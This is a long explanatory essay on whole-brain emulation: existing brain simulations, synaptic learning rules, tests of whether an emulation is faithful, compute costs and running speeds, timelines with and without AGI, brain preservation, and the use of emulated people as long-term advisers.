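The largest detailed model of a mouse's brain covers only the cortex. According to SciTechDaily, a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions ran it in 2025 on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. It has nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, and its neurons have branches and realistic membrane currents. Since no mouse connectome exists, the team built the network from databases of cell types and of the connections between regions, so the model does not reproduce any particular mouse's brain. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called it a technical milestone that shows larger models are possible.

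Models with as many neurons as a human brain are much cruder. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. Schons reports that they ran five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed, which would take ten hours. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. An MRI scan shows bundles of many thousands of axons, so nearly all the individual connections were guesses.

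*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reached 100 trillion synapses, close to the real number, again with wiring derived from MRI. To save memory, the program regenerates synapses from a formula each time it uses them instead of storing them all. This is a clever way to test a supercomputer, but it works only because the synapses contain nothing personal. A person's real synapses record a lifetime of particular events, and no short formula could regenerate them. These projects show that computers can handle as many parts as a human brain has, but they don't help determine what those parts should be.

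### Update rules, from milliseconds to weeks

A brain changes on several timescales at once, and the slower changes are harder to model.

| Timescale | What changes | How well researchers can model it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages and spikes | Well, if they know the cell's properties |
| A tenth of a second to seconds | Synapses briefly weaken or strengthen after use | Fairly well, with standard equations |
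| Minutes to hours | Synapses strengthen or weaken lastingly | Equations fit laboratory stimulation, but may fail for natural activity |
| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear | Poorly |

Most existing models stop at the first or second row. These are frozen-weights models, with no way to make lasting changes to synapse strengths. Such a model of a person might answer a question sensibly, because the knowledge it needs is already in its synapses. It could also hold a thought for as long as the relevant neurons kept firing. It would keep no trace of the thought afterwards, so an emulated person who read a chapter would not remember the beginning by the end.

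They could write notes and reread them, as people with severe amnesia do. But notes would not let them get better at a subject, grow used to an idea or gradually lose confidence in an old belief. They would start each rereading as the same person who died, so long reflection would be impossible.

Researchers have started to add learning to models of the fly brain, one type of synapse at a time. In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) let 18,674 connections change in Shiu's model, all running from the cells that encode odours to the cells that make the fly approach or avoid them. When an odour and a punishment come together, each connection weakens by η × e × d × w₀. Here e is the firing rate of the odour cell, d is the firing rate of the dopamine neurons that signal punishment, w₀ is the connection's original strength, and η is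 a constant, 5 × 10⁻⁶. If the odour cell fires 40 times a second and the dopamine neurons 100 times, the connection loses 2 per cent of its original strength.

After 30 pairings, the approach cells' response to the punished odour fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes a second, while responses to other odours barely changed. The model then learned to avoid a second odour almost as well as an untrained model would, and kept 88 per cent of what it had learned about the first.

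Much of this depended on choices that Asis made by hand. The model has no sense of pain, so Asis triggered the dopamine neurons directly. Asis also multiplied the strength of one group of connections by eight; multiplying by six instead roughly halved the learning. Asis chose the rate of forgetting too. The synapses recovered 1 per cent of their lost strength after each trial, so after 30 trials without punishment they kept 74 per cent of the change (0.99³⁰). Asis says this number is a check on the code and is not evidence about flies. In an emulated person, a constant like this would determine how long they remembered a conversation, and somebody would have to get it from measurements.

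### Why small errors could change a personality

Evidence from drugs, sleep and genes suggests that character is sensitive to the chemistry behind the update rules. SSRI antidepressants change how people process emotion. Benzodiazepines, prescribed for anxiety, make it harder to form new memories. Lack of sleep disrupts the protein production that lasting memories need. A one-letter difference in the gene for COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, may slightly affect how people think, though studies disagree. All of these leave most of the wiring in place. By contrast, some people lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery and can still think and talk.

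If this is right, an emulation with slightly wrong update rules would probably seem coherent at first. It would remember the person's life and speak in their style, but it would learn differently and have different moods, rather like someone permanently on a drug.

The comparison is imperfect, because many of these drugs also act directly on how neurons fire, so they do not isolate the update rules, and people who take antidepressants usually remain recognisably themselves. But a living brain can adjust to a drug, while a faulty rule would act at every synapse all the time. If it made synapses 0.1 per cent stronger each day than they should be, nobody would notice in the first week, but the synapses would be 44 per cent too strong after a year and 38 times as strong as they should be after ten years. Real neurons counteract such runaway growth, for instance by weakening all their synapses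 when they fire too much. An emulation would need those corrections too, with the right settings.

### Measuring the update rules

To learn an update rule, researchers need many examples of how a neuron of a known type, in a known state, changes after a known input. Brain scans and electrode recordings from living people are too coarse to provide these examples, and many different rules would fit the data.

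The most direct route is to grow human neurons in dishes from stem cells. Once the neurons mature, after one to three months, researchers would stimulate them, wait for a set time, fix them and measure their molecules. Fixation kills the cell, so each cell can be measured at only one moment, and tracking a change over a day requires many cells fixed at different times. Materials and microscope time would cost $30 to $100 per measurement. The total cost would be about $100 million for a million measurements and $5 billion to $10 billion for a hundred million.

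Nobody knows how many they would need. A million might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own rule regardless of its neighbours, but even a hundred million might be too few if the rules depend heavily on context. Neurons in a dish also lack the sleep, hormones and daily experience of a normal brain, so some of their rules might be different.

The other route is to calculate the rules from chemistry by simulating the molecules inside a synapse. Simulating ten seconds of one chemical pathway in a single dendritic spine took about 2,400 hours of processor time. Simulating a realistic set of pathways for minutes or hours would cost between $20,000 and $2 million per measurement, even with software rewritten for faster chips. Each run would reveal every molecule at every moment, so researchers might need 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than laboratory measurements, but that would not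 offset the higher cost. Experiments look like the better choice for now. Better algorithms could change this by making simulations cheaper, while experiments would still be limited by how fast neurons grow.

Most of this work would only need to be done once for the whole field, because people presumably differ much more in their wiring than in their update rules. Variation in drug responses suggests that the rules also differ somewhat from person to person. A faithful emulation would therefore probably need the person's genome as well as their scan, and a way to predict how their particular proteins alter the standard rules.

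### Testing whether an emulation is faithful

Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no agreed tests of whether an emulation is faithful. They want tests to cover how an emulation behaves in a body and how it responds to deliberate interference, such as silencing a group of neurons, as well as how well it predicts brain activity.

A commenter on *Less Dead* proposed a good early test of individual memory, which is to teach a living fly something difficult, scan it and see whether the emulation can do it. To rule out wishful interpretation, one team could train 20 flies, each to avoid one of two odours chosen at random, and a second team could emulate them without knowing which. If at least 16 emulations avoided the right odour, which would happen by luck only 0.6 per cent of the time, this would show that the scan and the model had captured a memory. To test the update rules, the researchers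 would then have to keep teaching the emulations new things and compare their rates of learning and forgetting with those of living flies of the same strain.

Passing a short test is weak evidence that a model would pass a long one. In the version of Minnick and colleagues' fly model that reached 95 per cent of the odour sources, about two thirds of the odour cells fired even when there was no odour. This did not affect navigation, but when the researchers switched on learning, the fly came to avoid the odour even if the punishment had arrived without it. To fix this, they had to reduce one class of connections to 15 per cent of their strength. Anyone who had tested only navigation would have concluded that the wiring and signs were good enough.

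Slow errors are even harder to catch. A steady drift that would transform someone within a year would be thousands of times smaller over an hour-long interview. An interview can also go well for the wrong reasons, as with the language model trained on a diary.

With a human volunteer, the most useful preparation would happen before death. The volunteer could answer a long set of questions twice, several months apart, and leave a sealed record of memories that nobody else knows. The emulated person's answers should then match the volunteer's about as closely as the volunteer's two sets matched each other, and the emulated person should recall the sealed memories. Success would be strong evidence that the copy was accurate at the start.

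No equivalent test exists for the following years, because the original is dead and nobody can find out how they would have changed. Researchers could only check whether emulated people in general change at about the same rate as living people of the same age. Running several copies of one person would not solve this, because the copies would all have the same update rules. If those rules were wrong, the copies could agree with one another and all be wrong in the same way.

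If an emulated adviser's values changed over ten years of subjective time, the operators would have to work out whether good reasons or a faulty update rule caused the change. Answers that take the adviser an afternoon depend much less on the update rules. Emulated people could therefore become trustworthy on questions they can answer quickly long before anyone had good reason to trust conclusions they reached over years of reflection.

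## Computing power, running cost and speed

A computer running an emulated person would have to keep the state of more than 100 trillion synapses in fast memory and fetch the relevant ones whenever a neuron fired. This would take tens of thousands of the AI chips that were standard in 2023 and cost roughly $40,000 to $125,000 an hour. The emulated person would probably think at one to four times human speed.

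### Why arithmetic is not the main limit

Programs that simulate spiking neurons usually advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. In each step, every chip updates the voltages of its own neurons and sends a list of those that fired to the chips that hold the receiving cells. Those chips look up each affected synapse and add its strength to the right neuron's input. The arithmetic for each synapse is simple, but the synapse data is scattered across memory, so processors spend most of their time waiting for it.

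CerebroSim, the 100-trillion-synapse simulation, is an extreme case. Feng and colleagues report that it sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, only about 1 per cent of the theoretical maximum for its 18,432 computers. Messages between processors averaged 357 bytes. Network links reach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes, so messages this small use about 4 per cent of a link's capacity.

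Processing power has grown faster than memory speed and the speed of links between chips for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, processing power has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and link speed 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, that compounds to about 59,000-fold for processing, 110-fold for memory and 29-fold for links.

### Estimates from 2008 and 2025

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what a human emulation would need at different levels of detail. They also projected when $1 million would buy enough processing power, assuming that supercomputers kept getting cheaper at the same rate.

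| Level of detail | Memory (petabytes) | Operations per second | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 8 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Neurons divided into electrical compartments | 10 | 10²² | 2033 |
| Chemical concentrations inside cells | 1,000 | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| States of protein complexes | 100,000 | 10²⁷ | 2052 |
| Single molecules | 3 × 10¹¹ | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

The first three rows cover the range that most of the workshop's participants favoured, and their processing requirements differ by a factor of ten million. The date in the first row was much too early. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, reached 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2024, and machines of that class typically cost about $600 million. The first row also seems to contain an error, because its inputs (10¹⁵ synapses, 10 operations each, 1,000 steps a second) multiply to 10¹⁹.

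The 2025 survey analyzes two scenarios. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The more detailed one models each neuron as five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley equations and includes synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen after use. Neither includes lasting changes to synapses, so both use frozen-weights models.

In the detailed scenario, simulating a neuron takes about 345 operations per step and simulating a synapse takes 8. With 10,000 steps a second, 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the total is 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and synapses account for 98 per cent of it.

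An H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies bought in bulk in 2023, can do about 67 trillion operations of this kind a second, so the arithmetic would need about 209,000 of them. The chip's advertised speed is much higher, but it applies to multiplying dense blocks of numbers, which is of little use for scattered synapses. Reading 16 bytes for every synapse at every step would need about nine million H100s, because each can read only 3 terabytes a second.

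### How many chips one person needs

Most of that work is unnecessary. If neurons fire about once a second on average, a given synapse receives no spike in 9,999 of every 10,000 steps. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, by calculating how far its state has decayed since the last one. At that firing rate, each synapse needs about 100 operations a second, compared with 80,000 when it is updated at every step. The neurons still need updating at every step, so the total falls only about 40-fold, to 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

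Sandberg and Bostrom expected event-driven programs to be no faster than time-stepped ones, because a neuron with 10,000 inputs receives a spike at almost every step. That is a good reason to update neurons at every step, but each synapse is still idle nearly all the time.

After this saving, about 5,000 H100s could do the arithmetic, or perhaps 15,000 once the program includes learning rules and runs less efficiently. Fitting the brain into memory is harder. A list of connections alone needs about 10 bytes per synapse. A running model that can learn must also store each synapse's recent activity and its progress towards lasting change, which raises the total to about 32 bytes per synapse, or 5 petabytes for the whole brain. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and rents for about $2 an hour.

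| What the memory holds | Petabytes | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every synapse, at full numerical precision | 5 | 62,500 | $125,000 |
| Every synapse, at reduced precision | 3.5 | 43,750 | $87,500 |
| Reduced precision, weakest 43 per cent deleted | 2 | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| Reduced precision, weakest 71 per cent deleted | 1 | 12,500 | $25,000 |

An estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with a central figure of 20,000 chips at $40,000 an hour, is too low unless the operators delete synapses. Storing all the synapses takes 3 to 5 petabytes, which requires 37,500 to 62,500 chips. The central estimate of 20,000 chips has room for less than half of the synapses.

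Synapse strengths are very uneven, so losing the weakest ones might barely affect what the person says next. But nobody has tested this in a detailed brain model, and learning can later strengthen weak synapses. For an adviser meant to think for years, 40,000 to 60,000 chips seems a safer estimate. If the brain has 1,000 trillion synapses, the top of the usual range, the emulation would need about six times as many chips.

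The existing supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, just enough for the first row of the table. Newer chips have more memory, so about 17,000 of Nvidia's 288-gigabyte Blackwell Ultra chips could store 5 petabytes, though each costs more to rent. Electricity is a small part of the cost. At 700 watts each, 20,000 H100s draw 14 megawatts, which costs about $1,400 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

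### How fast the person could think

To run at human speed, the computer must finish each 0.1-millisecond step in 100 microseconds. At five times human speed it has 20 microseconds, and at ten times it has 10.

With 20,000 chips, each chip holds 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them, even at reduced precision. That rules out running at ten times human speed. Each chip must also process about 390,000 synaptic events per step, assuming the operators have deleted enough synapses to fit the rest into memory. At 64 bytes per event, this takes another 8 microseconds if the memory runs at its full rated speed. Together, the two tasks use up the 20 microseconds, leaving no time for messages between chips.

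Five times human speed is therefore an upper limit. Scattered reads typically achieve only 10 to 30 per cent of a memory's rated speed. At that rate, processing the synapses takes 28 to 83 microseconds and the emulated person runs at 1.1 to 2.6 times human speed. Using 62,500 chips to hold every synapse would leave less work per chip and might raise the speed to 1.5 to 4 times human speed, again ignoring the time taken by messages.

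Actual simulations have been much slower. The Fudan model had 47.8 trillion synapses, a little over a quarter of the number assumed here. It ran 65 times slower than real time when its neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 119 times slower when they fired 30 times a second. An earlier Japanese model of the human cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, ran 578 times slower than real time. Both simulations used older hardware, and the Fudan neurons fired more often than most real ones do. Even so, an emulation running at five times human speed would be more than 300 times faster than the fastest of these runs.

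### A thousand years of thought

If the operators achieve five times human speed at $40,000 an hour, an emulated person could think about a question for 1,000 subjective years in 200 calendar years, or about 1.75 million hours, at a cost of $70 billion. At human speed and the same hourly price, the run would take 1,000 years and cost $350 billion.

The operators could instead run 100 copies for ten subjective years each. This also costs $70 billion and produces 1,000 years of thought in total, but it finishes in two calendar years. They would need two million chips at once instead of 20,000.

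However, no copy has thought for longer than ten years, or less than seven waking years if the emulation is faithful enough to need sleep. The copies could divide up a library or attack the same problem from 100 directions, and read one another's notes. But none of them would have spent a century thinking about one idea and revising their view of it. Adding copies cannot change this, because the longest any copy can think is the calendar time multiplied by the speed. If the living need an answer within a year, each copy has at most five subjective years to think.

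The two plans cost the same only if computing never gets cheaper. If the hourly price halved every three years for 30 years and then stopped falling, the 200-year run would cost about $1.6 billion, while the two-year run would still cost most of the original $70 billion. A patient operator could have the longer reflection for far less money. Keeping the project going for 200 years would be the hard part, although faster hardware would presumably shorten the wait.

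### Chips built for brains

Better hardware might make emulated people much faster. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), expects a typical emulated person to run at about a thousand times human speed, which would fit 1,000 subjective years into one calendar year. The physical argument for high speeds is that neurons work in milliseconds and electronic circuits in nanoseconds. The brain is also highly parallel, so operators could give each chip fewer neurons and run them faster. If cost rises in proportion to speed, an hour of subjective time costs the same at any speed.

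At 1,000 times biological speed, a 0.1-millisecond step lasts a tenth of a microsecond, during which a signal in an optical fibre travels about 20 metres. On the supercomputer that runs CerebroSim, a hop between computers takes about a microsecond. The brain's own slow signalling makes this delay easier to accommodate. In CerebroSim, a spike takes 76 steps on average to arrive, and the program uses that time to send messages early. If neighbouring neurons shared a chip, most long-distance messages could arrive in time even at very high speeds.

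The best evidence for faster hardware comes from a standard test circuit that represents one square millimetre of cortex, with 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. *Constructive community race* (2025) reports that competition between research groups cut the time and energy per synaptic event a hundredfold. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) set the speed record in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, running the circuit 22.7 times faster than real time on four Graphcore chips. These chips keep all their data in small memories next to the processors, so the processors spend little time waiting for it.

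Each chip has little memory, so a human brain, with about 570,000 times as many synapses as the test circuit, would need about 2.3 million of them. Adding chips may not increase speed. When Schöfmann and colleagues spread the same circuit over eight chips, it slowed to 15.6 times real time, because the extra communication took more time than the extra processors saved. A larger brain would give each added chip work to do, so this result does not rule out fast emulation. But the test used very simple neurons with fixed synapses, and the field's goal of 100 times real time is still far from being met.

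Neuromorphic chips, which copy some of the brain's organisation in their circuits, could be more efficient. The largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Intel's Hala Point, has 128 billion synapses, so emulating a human brain would take about 1,300 Hala Point systems. Schöfmann and colleagues note that Intel's Loihi chips limit how neurons can behave and the precision of synapse strengths. Nobody yet knows which update rules an emulated person needs, so building any particular set permanently into a chip would be risky.

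### Simpler neurons and distillation

Simpler neuron models would make emulation faster. One model Sandberg and Bostrom describe reproduces about as many firing patterns as the Hodgkin–Huxley equations with roughly a ninetieth of the arithmetic. In an event-driven program, where neurons account for most of the arithmetic, this would nearly eliminate the 11 microseconds spent on neuron updates. It would barely reduce memory use, because the number of synapses stays the same.

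Distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate a larger system, in this case the emulated person, could reduce both. In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. About 15 H100s could supply that much arithmetic. But matching human performance on tasks is much easier than preserving a particular person. A distilled network that matched only the person's words would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

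How well distillation works probably depends on the time span of the behaviour being copied. An emulation produces plenty of examples of what the person does in the next few seconds, especially if the trainers can record every spike and distil one brain region at a time. A copy that is cheap to run and answers short questions in character therefore seems plausible.

To learn how the person's beliefs develop over a decade, however, the network would need examples that each span a decade, and the operators would have to run the full emulation to produce them. A hundred such examples would cost $70 billion at the prices above, and those runs would already have given the operators the hundred answers they wanted.

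## When a human emulation could exist, with and without advanced AI

If research continues at its present pace, the first human emulation will probably come in the late 2040s at the earliest, and perhaps not until the 2090s. AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive work) will probably arrive well before that. Very capable AI might then finish the remaining work in two or three years. The most optimistic schedule is six months, but greater intelligence would not make cells grow faster. People who die before emulation is possible could be emulated only if their brains had been preserved.

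### Forecasts from the price of computers

Sandberg and Bostrom based their dates for emulation on when a project could afford the computer, which depends heavily on the budget and on which price trend continues. The 2033 date given earlier is for a model that divides neurons into electrical compartments, and it assumes a budget of $1 million and the price trend for supercomputers. On the slower trend for ordinary computers, the date would be 2068. With a budget of $1 billion, the dates on these two trends would be about 2022 and 2049. They concluded that if this level of detail is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier.

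The 2022 date passed without an emulation of any brain. The largest supercomputers now have roughly enough memory for a human brain, but nobody has a scan of one to load into them or the update rules needed to run the emulation.

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) included scanning and neuroscience as well. It simulated 100,000 possible futures. For each one, it randomly drew a required level of detail, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a path for computer prices, a start date within 30 years for serious scanning research, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would then take. Emulation arrived once computing, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. The median date was 2064, half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and 2.4 per cent came before 2040. These figures assume that emulation is possible.

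An earlier version of the model, which used different data on computer prices, gave a median of 2059 and a 10 per cent chance before 2040, four times the later version's figure. *Computing cost floor soon*, a blog post about the earlier version, objected that the model forces the cost of computing to approach a permanent floor by about 2040. Sandberg says that most of the inputs are personal guesses and that readers should take the predictions "with a great deal of salt".

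The model is more useful for showing how the last obstacle affects what happens next. Sufficient computing power arrived last in 56 per cent of futures, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. If computing power comes last, researchers will have emulated smaller animals years earlier, giving everyone plenty of warning. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent failure, and there might already be enough computers to run many emulated people at once. Neuroscience looks more likely to come last now than it did in 2014, because hardware is no longer so far behind.

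### Forecasts from the state of the laboratory

Writing in 2026, Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish in three to eight years. If that succeeds, a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons bases these estimates on what laboratories can do now, technological trends and dozens of conversations with experts. Schons calls them optimistic, and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer.

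The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, said in May 2026 that human emulation was "likely a few decades away". This is hardly independent support, because the institute was reporting on the survey that Schons led, and one of the institute's researchers co-authored it.

Nobody can record every neuron in a large living brain, so Schons's date for a human emulation depends on modellers inferring activity from the brain's structure and molecules, which Schons calls speculative. The first emulations would combine data from many brains and would not reproduce any particular person. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* adds that Schons's forecast seems to describe a model with frozen weights, which cannot learn. An emulated person who could serve as a long-term adviser would therefore come later than the late 2040s on this path, and neither source estimates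 how much later.

If no one has produced a convincing fly or zebrafish emulation by 2034, the projected dates for mouse and human emulations are probably too early as well.

### davidad's plan for uploads before 2040

In 2023 the researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, presented a plan that might produce human uploads before 2040 if it had unlimited funding. He discusses the plan with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and a host in the written dialogue *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*

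The plan is to image an entire brain with expansion microscopy, labelling many kinds of protein, and to train a machine learning system to turn the images into equations. The training data would come from brain organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers can record an organoid's activity while it is alive, then slice it, scan it and check whether a model built from the scan reproduces the recording.

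davidad's argument about what to record starts from the speed of thought. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even more quickly, too fast for chemicals to diffuse any further than across a synapse. Everything else involved must be electrical. Voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes, so the scan needs to capture the proteins in the membranes and can ignore most of what is inside the cell.

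The microscopes would be the main expense. Expanded 11-fold in each direction, the brain and spinal cord would fill 1.9 cubic metres. Imaging that volume at 10,000 cubic microns a second would take six million microscope-years. Finishing in ten years would therefore require about 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. The faster light-sheet microscopes described earlier would need about 16,000 microscope-years for a single pass, nearly 400 times fewer, if they can reach the necessary resolution. Cost is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2023.

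X-ray scanning would be even cheaper, at about $3 billion on davidad's figures. But X-rays can distinguish very few labels, so the method would work only if researchers could tell which receptors a synapse contains from its size and shape. To find out whether they can, they would first have to label the receptors in samples from every brain area.

davidad thought labelling enough kinds of membrane protein was the likeliest obstacle, and gave a 70 per cent chance that these proteins would hold the project up. Another participant was more worried about the cycle of experiment, scan, simulation and correction. When a model disagrees with the living tissue, the simulator could be wrong, the scan could be poor, or the brain could be using a signal that nobody measured. With enough adjustable parameters, researchers could make a bad model fit the data and never discover which.

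Readers pointed out that the argument from reaction times covers only fast thinking. One proposed test case was a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, uploaded just before the exam with synapses that could not change. The copy might well solve the problems using skills the medallist had built over months of practice, but it could never become good at anything else.

davidad replied that uploads made by any known process would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Even if someone solved that problem, davidad did not expect uploads to save the world from dangerous AI, which is partly why davidad no longer works on them. The plan's 2040 date, like Schons's, is therefore for a copy that could answer questions but not reflect on them for years.

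### Which steps AGI would speed up

AGI will probably come before any of these dates. The memo predicts it within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives "minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 (Digg, November 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly all groups had expected too little progress. Only company leaders were slightly too optimistic, so AGI may come somewhat later than Legg expects. Even if it came a decade later, it would still precede a human emulation in the late 2040s by about ten years.

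The forecasts above are therefore mainly useful if AI progress stalls or governments stop it. Otherwise, the relevant estimate is how long emulation would take once AI can do the research.

| Step | What better thinking could save | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing neurons | Nearly all the human labour | Computer time |
| Designing microscopes | Most of the engineering | Parts, factories and repairs |
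| Finding update rules in the laboratory | Badly chosen experiments | One to three months to grow each batch of neurons |
| Finding update rules by simulation | Most of the cost, if better methods exist | Computer time |
| Testing on mice | Analysis and some failed attempts | About two months per attempt |
| Scanning a human brain | Very little | Several weeks of chemistry, plus imaging |

Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole pipeline, because it has dozens of steps that depend on one another and many of them involve handling tissue. If a project would take 20 years, half thinking and half physical work, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need 10 years for the physical work. To finish in one year, it would also have to make the physical work ten times faster, by running more experiments at once and wasting fewer of them.

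That may be possible, because much of today's delay comes from laboratories being small, working separately and waiting for grants, rather than from the chemistry. An AI with billions of dollars could run thousands of experiments in parallel, though it would still need the results of the first batch before starting the second.

### The six-month schedule

The memo estimates that a human emulation would take about six months after AGI at best, and more realistically over a year. Most of the steps have to happen in order. Researchers need at least provisional update rules before they can test an emulated mouse, and they need a successful mouse emulation before they destroy a human brain by scanning it.

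The memo's schedule is dated from AGI but assumes superintelligent AI, which would make tracing almost free and find much better ways to simulate molecules. If superintelligence came three years after AGI, the emulation would presumably arrive up to three years later than scheduled.

The schedule also assumes that simulations can supply most of the update rules. Simulations currently cost more than growing and measuring real neurons, and unless better methods change this, researchers will have to rely on laboratory measurements. Making 100 million of these measurements would by itself take a year, even with about 6,000 microscopes and 500 automated systems for growing cells.

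Another assumption is that everything works the first time. If each two-month attempt at a mouse had an even chance of success, it would take four attempts, or eight months, to have a better than 90 per cent chance of at least one success. A cautious team might then want to try a monkey before a human, since nobody can repeat a failed human scan.

Finally, the schedule requires about $10 billion of equipment. At $200,000 each, that would buy 50,000 fast light-sheet microscopes, which could image a human brain in about four months. If the scan needed four passes to record 20 proteins, it would take 15 months. Manufacturers currently make only a few hundred research microscopes of this general type a year, so they would have to increase production more than a hundredfold while the mouse tests were under way. According to the memo, the supply of lasers, cameras and other parts would probably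 be the limit.

A human emulation could exist about two to three years after superintelligence, allowing a year for the update rules, eight months for the mice, a month for chemistry and 4 to 15 months for imaging. This assumes that someone wants an emulation enough to pay for it. A superintelligence might find a much faster way to scan, but according to the memo this is unlikely, because any method must still collect petabytes of data from throughout the brain.

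An adviser meant to think for a long time would take longer to test. At one to four times human speed, observing an emulated person for ten subjective years would take two and a half to ten calendar years. The operators could ask short questions in the meantime, but could not yet rule out slow changes in memory or character. Faster hardware would help more at this step than at any earlier one.

### Preservation as a bridge

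If someone dies in 2030, preservation lets their brain be kept until a laboratory can read it, whether in 2040 or 2080. It can also be kept until the method has worked on other people. In *Less Dead*, Nectome's Aurelia Song suggests that a client might allow destructive uploading only after 1,000 others had tried it and liked the result.

Nectome expects "very impressive uploading results" within a decade. If those results came from animals preserved with its kind of fixation, they would show whether the method keeps enough information. Anyone preserved before then takes the risk that it doesn't.

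Song promised in *Less Dead* to explain why preservation makes sense even if powerful AI is close. Nectome also paid for an essay on this, *Planning for preservation in the age of AI*, which considers what happens if AI goes well, kills everyone, slows down or has mixed results. The essay argues that if AI goes well, it could make revival possible within decades instead of centuries, but many old and sick people will die shortly before then. If the transition is chaotic, a fixed body could be kept without power in Arctic permafrost. The essay also argues that people who can wait for the future have less reason to rush AI development.

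The same short timelines can also be an argument against preservation. A healthy 40-year-old who expects AI to cure most diseases within ten years will probably never need it. And if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to revive the people in storage. One commenter in *Martin Randall's Shortform* argues that short timelines and a high risk of catastrophe make both cryonics and retirement savings less valuable, so the money is better spent on a holiday or a sabbatical. Another replied that they had run out of ways to buy more happiness now.

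Age makes a large difference to this argument. Suppose the technology to read a brain arrives in either 2036 or 2086, and the storage organisation has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year. The table shows the approximate chance that a person would die before the technology arrives and still be in storage when it does, assuming the way they die allows good preservation.

| Age in 2026 | Technology arrives in 2036 | Technology arrives in 2086 |
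|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3% | 70% |
| 80 | 50% | 35% |

Short timelines make the younger person much less likely to need preservation. They help the older person, who may well die within ten years either way but would spend about five years in storage instead of fifty. The younger person's costs could also fall, because a ten-year life insurance policy is cheap at 40. Insurance is less helpful for Nectome's service, which people buy in advance. But clients can transfer the service, so a 40-year-old could buy it now and give it to a dying parent.

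None of these percentages includes the chance that AI leaves anyone able and willing to read the brain. If that chance is 50 per cent, every number in the table halves. If it is 5 per cent, even the 80-year-old's best figure falls to 2.5 per cent. The essay for Nectome suggests that an AI that had killed everyone else might keep preserved people out of curiosity or to trade with aliens, but says not to put much hope in this.

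The price of preservation already reflects some of this risk. According to Harms in *Nectome*, the company sold preservations for as little as $20,000 until the end of April 2026, partly because of severe uncertainty about the world and about whether the company would succeed. Harms, an AI alignment researcher at MIRI, bought two.

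## Ways to consult an emulated person

Some questions may need more thought than a human life allows, such as what is good in itself, whose interests count, and how to use a future that could last billions of years. Some of the answers would also be hard to undo once people acted on them. If people sent self-copying probes to other galaxies with orders to build one kind of society, nobody could catch up with them to change the orders.

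An emulated person could help in two ways. Operators could run the emulation and ask the person questions. Or engineers could give an AI the goal of acting on whatever that person would conclude after long reflection, which the AI would estimate without anyone having to run the emulation. The second way needs less neuroscience, but it requires an AI that reliably pursues a goal written as a formula, and nobody knows how to build one.

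### The case for taking a long time

Suppose humanity has a 50 per cent chance of using its future well if it decides now, and that waiting a thousand years would waste 1 per cent of the future's potential value. Waiting is then worthwhile if it raises that chance above about 50.5 per cent. The argument weakens if something could go badly wrong during the wait, and it fails if long reflection doesn't improve people's judgement.

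The philosopher Toby Ord describes the long reflection in *The Precipice* (2020) as the stage after humanity makes itself safe from extinction and before it decides what to do with its future. Ordinary people would have to carry out this reflection over many generations, each learning the arguments again, whereas an emulated person could follow one argument for centuries.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives another, more urgent reason to hand the work to someone else in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a 2012 post announcing a proposal of this kind. He argues that people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on surviving it, and could leave as much of the philosophy as possible to "someone on a more relaxed schedule". One reader compared this to building a city on the Moon to solve global warming, and thought that living people should work out the answers themselves. Another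 replied that the plan does not require anyone to build the city, because an AI can pursue a goal that refers to an emulated person before anyone can run the emulation.

### Ideal observers, ideal advisers and coherent extrapolated volition

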